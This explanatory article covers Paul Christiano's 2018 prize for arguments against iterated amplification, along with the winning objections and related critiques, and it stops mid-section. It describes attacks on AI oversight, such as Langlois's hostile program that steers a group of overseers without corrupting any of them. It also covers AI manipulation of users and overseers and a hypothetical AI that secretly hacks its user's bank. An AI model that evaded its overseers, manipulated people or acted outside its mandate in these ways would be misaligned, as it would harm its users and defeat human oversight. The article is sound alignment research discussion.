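# Paul Christiano's 2018 prize for arguments against iterated amplification

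## Iterated amplification and the terms of the prize

In March 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification, his preferred approach to building safe AI, was doomed. In May he paid $5,000 to Wei Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois and $2,000 to William Saunders.

An AI is aligned, in Christiano's use of the word, if it is trying to do what its operator wants. One obstacle to alignment is that developers train a machine learning system with a signal that measures its performance, and for some tasks nobody can supply a good signal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network, jobs that no single person can do or evaluate. Developers tend to use a proxy instead, such as users' ratings,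 and a system that pursues high ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate the users. Training the system to copy a person avoids much of this danger, but a copy is not much more capable than the original. Iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA) is meant to exceed human ability while keeping most of the safety of copying.

### The cycle

Suppose a doctor, H, has to choose between two drugs for a patient. In iterated amplification, H is the overseer, the person who splits up tasks and supplies the training signal. A model may later take over this role.

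Developers begin by training a model, A[0], to imitate H. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra (2018) makes the generous assumption that A[0] is nearly as capable as H. Christiano and colleagues start from a model that answers at random, so H does all the work at first. Either way, the model is faster than a person, and developers can run many copies of it.

H now splits the question into ten parts, such as how well each drug worked in trials, whether the people in those trials were like this patient, and how each drug interacts with the patient's other medicines. H gives each part to a copy of A[0], reads the ten answers, and decides. This step is called amplification. A person (or a trained model) answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of the current AI. It takes more work than asking A[0] once, but it should lead to a better decision.

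Distillation comes next. Developers train a new, faster model, A[1], to reproduce what H and the ten copies did together, so that A[1] gives in one go the answer that the whole group reached. H then works with copies of A[1], developers train A[2] on the results, and so on. In Cotra's notation:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The number of basic answers behind each decision grows because the questions are nested. When H asks a copy of A[1] whether the trial patients were like this one, A[1] answers roughly as H would have done after putting ten smaller questions to A[0]. The decision about the drugs then rests on 10 × 10 = 100 basic answers, although H read only ten. After n rounds, A[n] draws on up to 10ⁿ basic answers, or a million after six rounds. This is an upper limit because each distilled model loses something and not every question needs ten parts. Christiano and colleagues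 describe the result, if all goes well, as an approximation to "an exponentially large team of copies of H". The splitting need not be efficient, because the next model has something to learn from if ten helpers improve the answer even slightly.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It used a neural network to guide a slow search for good moves, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and then searched again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who wins, but no equivalent rules exist for the question about the two drugs. There, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and combines the parts.

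In October 2018, after the prize had closed, Christiano and colleagues published a test of the cycle on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied to 64 items many times. The position after 2k shuffles can be found by asking where the item lands after k, then asking the same question from that position. A hand-written program played the part of H, and a second model learned to imitate it. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. It learned almost as quickly as ordinary training, with about twice the computation per question. So the cycle can be stable without an outside score. The test gives no evidence on whether people can split up questions like the doctor's, since no person did the splitting. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning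 complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its "very early stages".

### Why alignment might survive each round

A more capable A[n] is useful only if it still tries to help. Cotra's case for optimism resembles a proof by induction. Each copy of A[0] does only what a human assistant would do, and H coordinates the copies, so the group should still be working for H. If developers then distil the group into A[1] by narrow methods such as imitation, which add no new behaviour, A[1] should be aligned too, and the same reasoning applies to A[2]. Cotra presents both steps as hopes and adds the condition that some people must be capable enough to eventually solve anything that any intelligence could, given unlimited time, memory and assistants.

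One worry is that each round distorts the original aim slightly, so that little of it is left after a hundred rounds. Christiano's reply depends on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help its user and keep that user informed and in control, even when it misjudges what the user wants. Suppose A[3] is wrong about how much the patient minds nausea. If it is corrigible, it treats its view as a guess, asks when the matter is important, and tries to make A[4] more accurate. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility*, first posted in June 2017, called this a "broad basin of attraction": an AI that starts close enough will move towards what the user wants. He compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas pessimists pictured them on a balance beam. He also wrote that the argument was "not at all formal".

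*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, attributes most of the assurance of alignment to audits and penalties during training, rather than to imitation. Each new model is stronger than the one before it but weaker than the amplified group that trains it, so the group can audit the new model's reasoning at random and penalise it severely for anything subversive. If corrigibility turned out not to be safely learnable, or not robust, Christiano would feel "way more pessimistic" about the entire agenda.

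Two further techniques are supposed to protect the cycle from failures of individual copies. Reliability amplification combines several copies' answers, for example by voting, so that the whole errs less often than one copy. If each of three copies errs a fifth of the time, and they err independently, a majority vote is wrong about a tenth of the time. Voting doesn't help when an input, such as a persuasive bad argument, misleads every copy in the same way. Security amplification is an attempt to address this by making the whole system harder to corrupt with a hostile input than any single overseer is.

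Christiano's idea for security amplification was to limit what each overseer sees. Saunders later introduced the terms "high-bandwidth oversight", in which an overseer may read whole inputs, and "low-bandwidth oversight", in which an overseer may see only small pieces from a limited set. The set is small enough that developers could hope to check how the overseer reacts to the pieces in it. Meta-execution is Christiano's scheme for working under low-bandwidth oversight, in which overseers pass around pointers to information without reading all of it. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series of essays that began to appear that October, listed reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution under "possible approaches".

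### Competing with a learning algorithm

Christiano's long-term goal was to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. If safe AI were much weaker than unsafe AI, a country or company in a race would have a reason to build the unsafe kind. In 2018 he was working on counterparts to two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial to do whatever earns more reward. One was "model-free" reinforcement learning, which learns what to do without planning ahead through a model of the world. The other was the kind behind AlphaZero, which does plan ahead.

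Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's essays, found this hard to define precisely. A strong enough reinforcement learner could learn to run any other AI design inside itself, so competing with it would seem to mean competing with every possible AI. Christiano answered in the comments on his announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), that he wanted to match the learning algorithm itself, and that whatever the trained agent might later build or use was a separate problem.

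### The rules and the six obstacles

Christiano posted the offer on the discussion forum LessWrong on 8 March 2018, according to the forum's *Bounties (closed)* page. Entries closed on 20 April, and he announced the results on 8 May. Entrants only had to post a comment linking to a paper, a blog post, some code or anything else, and work published before the offer was eligible. Christiano would divide at least $10,000 among his one to three favourites. He would judge the entries himself or perhaps delegate the judging, and he wrote, "I make no promise that my decisions will be defensible." The offer was separate from the AI Alignment Prize, a broader contest then running.

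He also said that the contest was not meant to be fair. Because he had never set out his ideas clearly, an outsider might struggle to refute them even if they were badly wrong, so he did not want anyone to treat a lack of winning objections as support for the approach. The prize could therefore produce evidence against iterated amplification but hardly any in its favour.

Christiano listed six obstacles that he already thought might be fatal:

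1. Some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to split up safely. Security amplification might be impossible for a related reason.
2. Amplification may run into the same fundamental problems that occupy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and work only once people understand thinking much better than they do.
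3. Amplification may magnify some kinds of error, or of harmful optimisation, in ways that nobody can easily control or study in advance.
4. Corrigibility may be incoherent, or too hard to learn. It may give less protection against mistaken predictions than he was counting on, or be lost during amplification.
5. It may be impossible to make a model keep a safety property such as corrigibility in the worst case, on every input it could meet.
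6. Informed oversight, in which the overseer understands what the trained system is doing well enough to judge it, may be impossible even if amplification works. He thought this likeliest where the overseer has to decide what would be catastrophic.

The list set a high bar for entrants. It already included the concern that corrigibility might be hard to learn, so merely pointing this out would tell Christiano nothing new.

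### The standard of proof

Christiano wanted an argument that "plays both sides" by identifying a problem, trying the plausible repairs, and showing that they systematically fail. He called this establishing a universal quantifier over potential solutions, a term from logic that here means showing that every possible repair fails. He allowed strange scenarios and unlikely adversaries because he hoped for a method that would knowably work even under very pessimistic assumptions.

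Dai asked how anyone could show such a thing. Dai argued that one might define the problem formally and prove that it has no solution, but someone else could always propose another definition of the same informal problem that does have one. Dai also asked whether Christiano could point to arguments of this kind that had changed his mind.

Christiano gave three examples. A comment of Dai's on security amplification had ruled out some lines of argument and forced him to lower his goals, although he thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form. The second example was a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones. Some people hoped to make it safe by giving extra weight to the predictions that matter most, but Taylor argued that this approach fails completely if the weights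 are even slightly wrong. Her post left Christiano very sceptical of similar fixes. In the third example, he gave up his own idea of getting robust behaviour from an implicit ensemble of models after a construction of Taylor's and conversations with people at MIRI convinced him that even a good mathematical guarantee would be of mediocre use.

Christiano pointed out that none of this used heavy mathematics, and he conceded that "universal quantifier" had been a sloppy phrase. He wanted informal reasoning that ends in the informal conclusion "we won't be able to find a way around this problem". He did not expect a proof to be convincing by itself, for the reason Dai gave. His request is more reasonable than the original wording suggests, but it leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, and Christiano was judging arguments against his own idea.

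### Cost and scope

Saunders asked how much extra cost would make the approach unworkable. Let C be the cost of an unaligned AI and E the extra cost of making an aligned one that performs as well. Christiano was aiming for sublinear overhead, where E/C falls towards zero as AI systems become more complex. If E were the square root of C, for instance, a system costing $1 million would need an extra 0.1%, and one costing $1 trillion only an extra 0.0001%. An argument that the overhead was a constant multiple of C, such as 1 or 10 times, would make him pessimistic and would qualify for the prize, though he would not call the approach doomed. If E grew faster than C, he would "consider that doom".

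An entry could therefore win with less than the offer's headline required. Christiano hoped the method would scale indefinitely for any fixed AI design. An argument that it "tops out" at some clear point would also count, even though he expected much of the work's value to come from cases where it did top out.

Christiano's test of scope excluded an objection if the same problem would arise with a secure human in the AI's place, meaning a person whom no input can corrupt, or with a very clever human or a large group of them. For example, an AI that recommends the wrong drug because the published trials were fraudulent has not failed at alignment, since an honest and careful doctor would be fooled too. An AI that recommends whichever drug will please its overseer has failed. The line is harder to draw when the AI learns from people who are open to manipulation. Christiano granted that this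 could count as an alignment problem by his own definition, but he preferred to set it aside because it arises with or without AI.

Christiano gave the cost thresholds and the secure-human test only in his replies to comments, so anyone who worked from the announcement alone did not know all the criteria. He said afterwards that he had learned from the process where he could communicate more clearly.

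The two larger awards went to arguments about obstacles already on Christiano's list, and he classed the entry that won the smallest as clarification. He gave the reasons below in *Prize for probable problems*.

| Winner | Amount | Christiano's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $5,000 | Points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, in a post and the discussion around it |
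| Eric Langlois | $3,000 | An "intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than it looks |
| William Saunders | $2,000 | A clear explanation of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme; a clarification, not a new observation |

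## Can the task be split into small enough pieces?

Saunders won $2,000 for pointing out that people who judged iterated amplification could easily have the wrong version of it in mind. The winning post, *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, contrasts two kinds of overseer. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can and hand out sub-tasks, like the doctor choosing between two drugs. Saunders had mostly pictured this version. Dai recalled that Christiano had described his approach that way at first. By 2018, however, Christiano was relying on low-bandwidth oversight, in which nobody reads more than a few words at a time. Dai's $5,000 argument is about the information those few words leave out.

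### Why nobody may read the whole question

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person on the other end. An attack might be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or a string of words that exploits some quirk of the human mind. An enemy could put one in the original question, or one copy of the overseer could find one by chance and pass it to other copies in its answers. The risk rises as amplification goes on, because each additional copy is another chance to encounter an attack.

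Christiano hoped that simple questions would be safe. To make "simple" precise, he imagined drawing questions at random by a mixture of methods, one of which is to draw a big question and then take a sub-question that comes up in answering it. The complexity of a question Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q. A tailor-made piece of manipulation has a tiny probability and therefore a high complexity. If overseers can split every question into pieces less complex than the simplest attack, no overseer ever reads an attack.

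Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition, but it shows why the loss of context that Dai objected to is necessary to make the pieces safe. A question about when some event happened is simple because it could have come up in explaining the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or many other things. If each question splits into 16 parts, each part has to drop about five bits of information about its parent, enough to leave 32 equally likely candidates for the parent question.

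Christiano felt "pretty safe" if each piece had 10⁸ possible inputs and "pretty unsafe" if it had 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between attacks would start. He estimated that ten people, each inventing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million a year. He thought that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a team could test the equivalent of 100 million random questions.

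Saunders converted these guesses into amounts of text and image. A set of 10⁸ inputs covers about ten words of typical English, five arbitrary letters, or six pixels of an image with 16 shades of grey. A set of 10³⁰ inputs covers about 38 words, 20 letters, or 24 pixels.

With so few possible inputs, a lookup table could replace the human overseer. Developers would fill it in advance by collecting a person's response to every input. At a minute each, 10⁸ responses would take about 190 years of non-stop work, or one year for 800 people working 40 hours a week. Saunders therefore argued that anyone who doubts that many copies of a fixed table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

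Saunders concluded that this version is no longer "learning to reason from humans", because people would first have to work out how to reason in small explicit steps, which the AI would then learn. Christiano's own example of image recognition also relies on such steps. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, defends that by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest player wins quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify images. Perhaps it could, but it would be using steps that people don't use to recognise a cat.

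High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight are different schemes, so iterated amplification can't be credited with the advantages of both at once. High-bandwidth overseers bring common sense about what people want, and developers could have built some version of that scheme in 2018. Low-bandwidth overseers would more plausibly stay secure as the system grows. Saunders's post leaves open whether low-bandwidth oversight can work, and Saunders was only "more nervous" about it afterwards.

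### Skills that need the whole input

Dai's post, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, was mostly a reply to Christiano's essay, and Dai had not entered it for the prize. Christiano asked in the comments whether he could count it as an entry, and Dai agreed. The prize offer therefore can't have done much to prompt the post, though the award also covered the long discussion around it.

The argument starts with the example of translation. A fluent speaker of English and French can translate a sentence but can't write down all the knowledge they use to do it. Dai compared this knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a neural network, which people can use only by giving the network the kind of input it was trained on. For a translator, that input is a sentence and its context. If ten people each see two words of the sentence, they can't use most of what they know about French.

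Christiano had already accepted this much in *Universality and security amplification*. He proposed splitting tasks anyway, conceded that translation quality "will fall", and expected that the system might eventually know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system could still become very capable in other ways and learn to use outside experts safely.

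Dai extended this reasoning to helpfulness. Before splitting up a request, an overseer has to understand it and decide what would serve the user. Dai tried to describe this process, in which the overseer builds a model of the user from the available information and a lifetime's knowledge of people, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for a course of action that respects the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. Much of this may be as hard to put into words as translation. An overseer who works on fragments would take language too literally and wouldn't notice the mistake, because seeing that a sentence is ambiguous requires a good grasp of the language.

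A sufficiently amplified system might make up for the loss by learning from books, recordings and conversations with people. Dai objected that if the small-scale overseers contribute only literal-minded steps, it's unclear what they add to ordinary machine learning from the same sources. Dai also objected that the people outside are as corruptible as the overseer was. The AI may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted version if it questions them in large pieces, but it won't get the knowledge by using small ones. Dai saw no clear way for the AI to learn corrigibility safely.

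In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Dai said more bluntly that iterated amplification could at best either be aligned, if it split tasks finely enough, or match the best AI of its day, but not both.

### The AI that hacks a bank

Dai illustrated the danger with an AI whose user asks it to make some money. The AI undetectably hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong.

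Christiano considered this a failure of competence, not corrigibility, because the AI has misjudged what the user wants. He expected a competent AI to avoid such an easy mistake. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would correct it, or if it cut back the usual ways of informing people and getting feedback. An AI has to do these things actively, so he thought developers had a better chance of preventing them than of preventing every error. He also thought hacking a bank was not nearly severe enough to push an AI out of the "basin of attraction" around what its user wants.

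Saunders was more hopeful than Dai about low-bandwidth oversight, but he still classed the example as a failure of the AI's intentions. On this reading, the AI had a rough model of the user's morals and optimised too hard for it. To avoid that, an overseer needs to know that rough models are dangerous to optimise, which people could teach it beforehand without knowing anything about the particular user.

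So the three readers were using "corrigibility" in at least two ways. Dai pointed out that Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* includes helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require a nearly human understanding of people. Christiano replied that he had meant the AI should help as well as it can, with no minimum level required, and agreed that the essay was unclear. Dai added a note at the top of the post saying that it didn't use "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to what he had published and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current best guess about how amplification could work.

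### What the correction leaves standing

Under Christiano's definition, an AI can be corrigible even if it lacks the unspoken knowledge of a translator or a friend. So the argument no longer shows that splitting a task turns an AI against its user, but three difficulties remain.

The AI may be too poor a judge of people to be useful or safe. Dai expected it would either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano agreed that a small core of simple questions and answers couldn't reliably detect ambiguity, but hoped this ability would grow with amplification. He didn't expect the resulting AI to be much more dangerous than a human assistant, because he thought subtle, well-meant errors were rarely catastrophic. The commenter zhukeepa thought such errors could easily be catastrophic, and compared the AI to an outside chief executive who lacks the founder's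 understanding of the company. Neither Christiano nor zhukeepa had much evidence about how often such errors would be disastrous.

Overseers also need more than good sense to split tasks corrigibly. Suppose an overseer divides "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The second question leads the system to pursue a guess about the user as if it were certain, even though both questions sound harmless. Christiano recommended asking what to do given that the first answer is only a best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. Saunders suggested preparing overseers at length with training, a manual and attempts to trick them. Dai answered that people following such detailed instructions on tiny inputs would be "human transistors", and asked why developers shouldn't write the algorithm down and run it on a computer.

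Christiano's main answer was that the algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and that amplification could then provide a fast approximation of it. He put the chance of something like this at about 50% if iterated amplification worked at all. This is a large concession to Saunders's point, because the system would then rest on a method of reasoning that people had made explicit and wouldn't need a human overseer.

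The last difficulty is lost performance, which matters because Christiano wanted to compete with unsafe systems. He argued that learning from human experts was a separate technique that he didn't have to match. Dai thought a reinforcement learning algorithm would eventually learn the same tacit skills by itself.

Christiano and Dai tried to settle the question with an example. Christiano proposed turning the source text into a representation of its meaning, then putting that into the target language. An overseer would divide a sentence in two, ask for the plausible meanings of each half, and ask which combinations made sense. Other overseers would check for idioms or search a database for similar phrases. Dai's test sentence said that "some of the undisciplined children" in a man's class couldn't keep still for more than a few seconds. This could describe what some of the children did, or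 what undisciplined children in the class tended to be like. Christiano easily found the first reading, but he wasn't sure the procedure could reach the second without a very large database search or a deliberate search through nearby meanings.

This exchange raised two further problems. A neural network can learn to translate from pairs of sentences without learning linguistics, but Christiano's procedure has to learn linguistics along the way, which may be harder. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on the method. Dai also asked how the system would improve after a customer returned a bad translation. Ordinary training adjusts every weight that contributed to an error, but in Christiano's procedure nobody could say which of exponentially many small answers to change. Saunders sketched a counterpart to ordinary training. Christiano expected to add the failure to a stored set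 of experiences and trust whatever mechanism made decisions from them, though he wasn't sure what that mechanism should look like.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Both sides wanted experiments. Dai had sent the post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research organisation. Ought studied factored cognition, in which many people each do a small piece of a thinking task without seeing the rest. Saunders later worked on the factored cognition experiments, which Owain Evans presented on LessWrong as a way to learn whether iterated amplification and related approaches could work.

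In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the other steps or the review. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

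People shown a claim without its argument did no better than chance. On 49 arguments with two levels, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose the scoring settings after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The results did not show that two levels were better than one. This small exploratory study is modest evidence that people can judge a text in pieces.

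The mistakes are more informative than the scores and include practical examples of Dai's ambiguous sentences. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, which seemed to fit quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from scattered details, such as a character having finished college, but no short quotation corrected the impression. In another review, the praise for a film was clear from a whole paragraph but hardly showed in any single sentence.

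Ought blamed other errors on badly written claims and arguments, and expected larger trees of argument to help. However, the judges had an easier job than Christiano's overseers would have. A single 200-character quotation is about 35 words, near the top of Saunders's range, and judges could see several at once. The experiment also measured accuracy about films, not corrigibility. A commenter suggested testing whether overseers without context could spot deceptive advice, but was told that Ought had no plans to do so.

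### Language models that split their work

Language models now routinely split long tasks, and this sometimes improves their results. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) both describe models that open a separate context for a subtask, solve it there and return only the answer, which is very close to the amplification step. A model's accuracy tends to fall as its input grows, so shorter inputs can help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, and was cheaper per query, when only the smaller model split the input.

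This supports high-bandwidth amplification and refutes any general claim that a system must see everything at once to do well, but it provides little evidence about ten-word pieces. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a default limit of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. In prompts printed in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), one call receives the full text of the problem and plans the split, and only the later calls work without it. The planner must copy each sub-question word for word, presumably because rewording can lose part of the meaning. The models that handle the small pieces were also trained on vast amounts of ordinary text. A model that already knows French is in a much better position than an overseer who has learned only a table of short answers.

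Machine translation, which is Dai's example, is a closer test. *DocHPLT* (2025) compares models trained on single sentences, on blocks of two, five and ten sentences, and on whole documents. Quality generally rose with block size up to ten sentences, but whole-document training did consistently worse than ten-sentence blocks. Among the exceptions, one model did better with less context when translating from English into Malayalam and Urdu. In *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025), models trained on documents beat sentence-level models on every benchmark, and models that translated in blocks did better when they could use the surrounding text.

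A single English sentence usually falls within Saunders's range of 10 to 38 words, and ten sentences far exceed it. So translation loses quality when the pieces are about the size Christiano had in mind, as he and Dai both expected, although the best size is well short of a whole document. Christiano proposed passing representations of meaning between small pieces, which these models don't do, so an elaborate scheme like his might recover some of the loss. The results support Dai on performance, but they don't show whether an AI that works in fragments would stay corrigible.

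In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems that Dai had tried to make easier to understand. It includes corrigibility and iterated amplification and links to the prize-winning post, but adds no new argument about either. When a commenter asked whether anyone had made progress on the listed problems, Dai replied that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and had attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

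## Hostile inputs and errors that build up

Even if overseers could do useful work on ten-word pieces, and no piece ever harmed the person who read it, Christiano still needed to show that a group behaves corrigibly as long as every individual in it does. He set out to argue this in *Universality and security amplification*. Langlois won $3,000 for a reason to doubt it, and several critics who won nothing objected to it for other reasons.

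### An attack that corrupts nobody

Christiano had mostly thought of an attack as something that breaks one overseer. In a 2016 example, he imagined an AI that fails whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Meta-execution offers some protection because the system can work out what a sentence means without any overseer reading the whole sentence. One overseer sees a single word, and others handle only a pointer to a sentence made of certain words. Overseers can also behave partly at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them into producing the phrase themselves.

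Langlois's attack can work without compromising any individual overseer. It relies on the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer with a long tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. With the right instructions, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A group of overseers could imitate it by keeping one pointer to the contents of the tape and another to the position of the head. Each overseer would look at one symbol, write its replacement and pass the pointers on. Computer scientists call a system that can run any program Turing complete. If the overseers' system is Turing complete in practice, an input can contain a program, and whoever wrote the input decides what the whole system does, even though each overseer has done only a small, innocent job.

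Langlois conceded that even if meta-execution could run any program, some AIs built on it might not be able to. Developers could try to build one that never treats its input as instructions, but the ability to run any program tends to arise by accident. On common processors, for example, a single instruction that only moves data is enough to compute anything. Langlois compared the problem to return-oriented programming, an attack in which the attacker can't add code to a program but gains some influence over the order in which its existing code runs. The attacker combines legitimate fragments to do something the programmers never intended, and someone checking each fragment separately would find nothing wrong. Langlois suspected that any system able to answer general questions would have the same weakness, even with limits on its time and memory.

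Langlois included a further point from Saunders in *Prize for probable problems*. Developers might have to accept that the system can run any program, and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, the low-bandwidth limit that protects each overseer may make the system as a whole worse at detecting an attack. Someone who reads a whole input may notice that it looks strange, but an overseer who sees one symbol and two pointers can't.

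The argument shows that a hostile input could exist, but not that anyone could find it. Christiano measured security by how hard a bad input is to find, and if that is hard enough, nobody will come across one in practice. Langlois also pointed out that people are roughly Turing complete, but a person can work out on paper what a program would print without doing what the printout recommends. An attacker has to control the system's final answer, not just some of the calculations along the way. Return-oriented programming does this by exploiting a mistake that lets data change the order of execution. Langlois did not identify such a mistake in meta-execution, though splitting up a task is much like programming, and programmers regularly make such mistakes.

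Christiano had considered another attack that might survive splitting. A wrong argument might be convincing, an outline of how the overseers judged it might be convincing too, and so on at every level. More rounds wouldn't make such an argument harder to find. He had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument like this and wasn't sure he should call it an attack. Langlois's version is harder to dismiss because the hostile program doesn't have to convince anyone.

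In a note he later added to his 2016 discussion of security amplification, Christiano wrote that the basic approach was still plausible but that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't give a reason there. Langlois may have contributed to the change, as may Dai, whose earlier comment had already forced Christiano to lower his goals. Some years later, a reader searched LessWrong and found one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years. The reader asked whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had found it too hard, or were too few to work on everything.

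The second half of Langlois's comment, which won no prize, questioned whether iterated amplification had any advantage over other designs. An overseer can easily turn amplification into a search by asking what an action would lead to and how good that outcome would be, then asking the same about the next action. This goes wrong if the overseer misjudges some outcomes, and Langlois thought that rules to prevent it would be as hard to write as rules for an ordinary computer. Langlois also asked why developers shouldn't directly train a powerful AI to be corrigible, if every model in the series has to be corrigible anyway. One reply was that they should, if they could train it without the more powerful corrigible agent that amplification is meant to supply.

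### Good parts and a bad whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had a more general doubt about groups, which he wrote down on 16 March 2018, eight days after Christiano announced the prize. It was not a winning entry. He argued that a system can have aligned parts without being aligned, and illustrated this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. An English speaker who follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols could be part of a system that understands Chinese without understanding Chinese themselves, so they couldn't use the system to order a dish they like. Similarly, thousands of decent people who each spend a day on a fragment of a plan can't apply their decency to the plan if none of them understands it.

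Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. He asked how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra in a day, could invent it together. They might do so by mechanically operating a Turing machine that ran a powerful AI, but then their good intentions would have no influence on that AI. This is close to Langlois's argument, except that Langlois feared an enemy would supply the program, while Yudkowsky feared the group would have to run one to be clever at all.

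Christiano thought that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He did not claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole, and he agreed that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed so that they could run experiments.

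Harmful optimisation can arise without anyone intending it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a group that wants to raise YouTube's revenue and sets a subgoal of getting more views. Another group pursues the subgoal competently, but without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times. The FAQ lists preserving alignment through amplification as an open question.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong described another source of error in a critique he posted in March 2018 and entered for the prize. An overseer asks many copies of the AI for a plan and stops at the first plan it likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce likeable plans quickly. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the overseer accepts half of the manipulative plans but only 1% of the honest ones. About 5% of the accepted plans are then manipulative. If the next model reproduces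 that mixture and the overseer chooses in the same way, the share rises to 71%, and after a third round to 99%. These numbers are invented and leave out the audits Christiano relied on, but they show how a habit that looks harmless can become a strong optimisation pressure in a few rounds.

Armstrong also objected to the phrase "preserving alignment". He argued that a spam filter may be aligned only because it can't send messages, so people can't infer from its good behaviour how a more powerful successor with harder tasks would behave. Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which doesn't require a complete list of the user's values.

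Armstrong answered in April with a second post, *The limits of corrigibility*. He imagined a valet whose elderly employer wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. A representative selection seems fair, but fairness is harder to define if the employer has only vague ideas about what matters to him, or is becoming senile and denies it. Armstrong concluded that an AI can't be corrigible in a strong sense unless it works out what people really value, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so. He still thought weaker versions could be useful.

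Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely. He suggested a test based on what the AI is trying to do. If he asked the AI about the purpose of a conversation and it said it wanted to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it hid its purpose, further questions would force it to invent an elaborate set of lies. He therefore expected a clear difference between a corrigible AI and an incorrigible one. Dai thought that an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy could pass this test and still talk its user into a mistake. The user's new opinions would then become the standard the AI tried to follow. Christiano accepted this as a real problem but gave it a lower priority, and said he wasn't hoping for an AI that rules out moral error.

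Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would avoid much of the trouble, because a perfect copy of a good person has that person's properties and no others. But an AI capable of perfect imitation would already be extremely powerful, and he saw no safe way to build it. An imperfect imitation has no such guarantee. Developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, for instance, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals.

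Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He was relying on informed oversight and on ways of making a model reliable in the worst case, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible. He had already named both as possible obstacles when he announced the prize, so Yudkowsky was explaining in more detail why they mattered, and he did not show that they were insurmountable. Christiano called Yudkowsky's points "legitimate difficulties". Yudkowsky didn't think the approach worked in its present state, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

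### One miss anywhere in the chain

In a comment on the announcement, another entrant tried to work out how fast failures accumulate. The commenter described a system in which an AI that isn't confident of its answer hands the question to the previous version, and so on until the question reaches the human. Each version has to recognise which questions are beyond it. One that is too cautious creates extra work for the human, while one that is too confident may teach the next version something false or take a harmful action.

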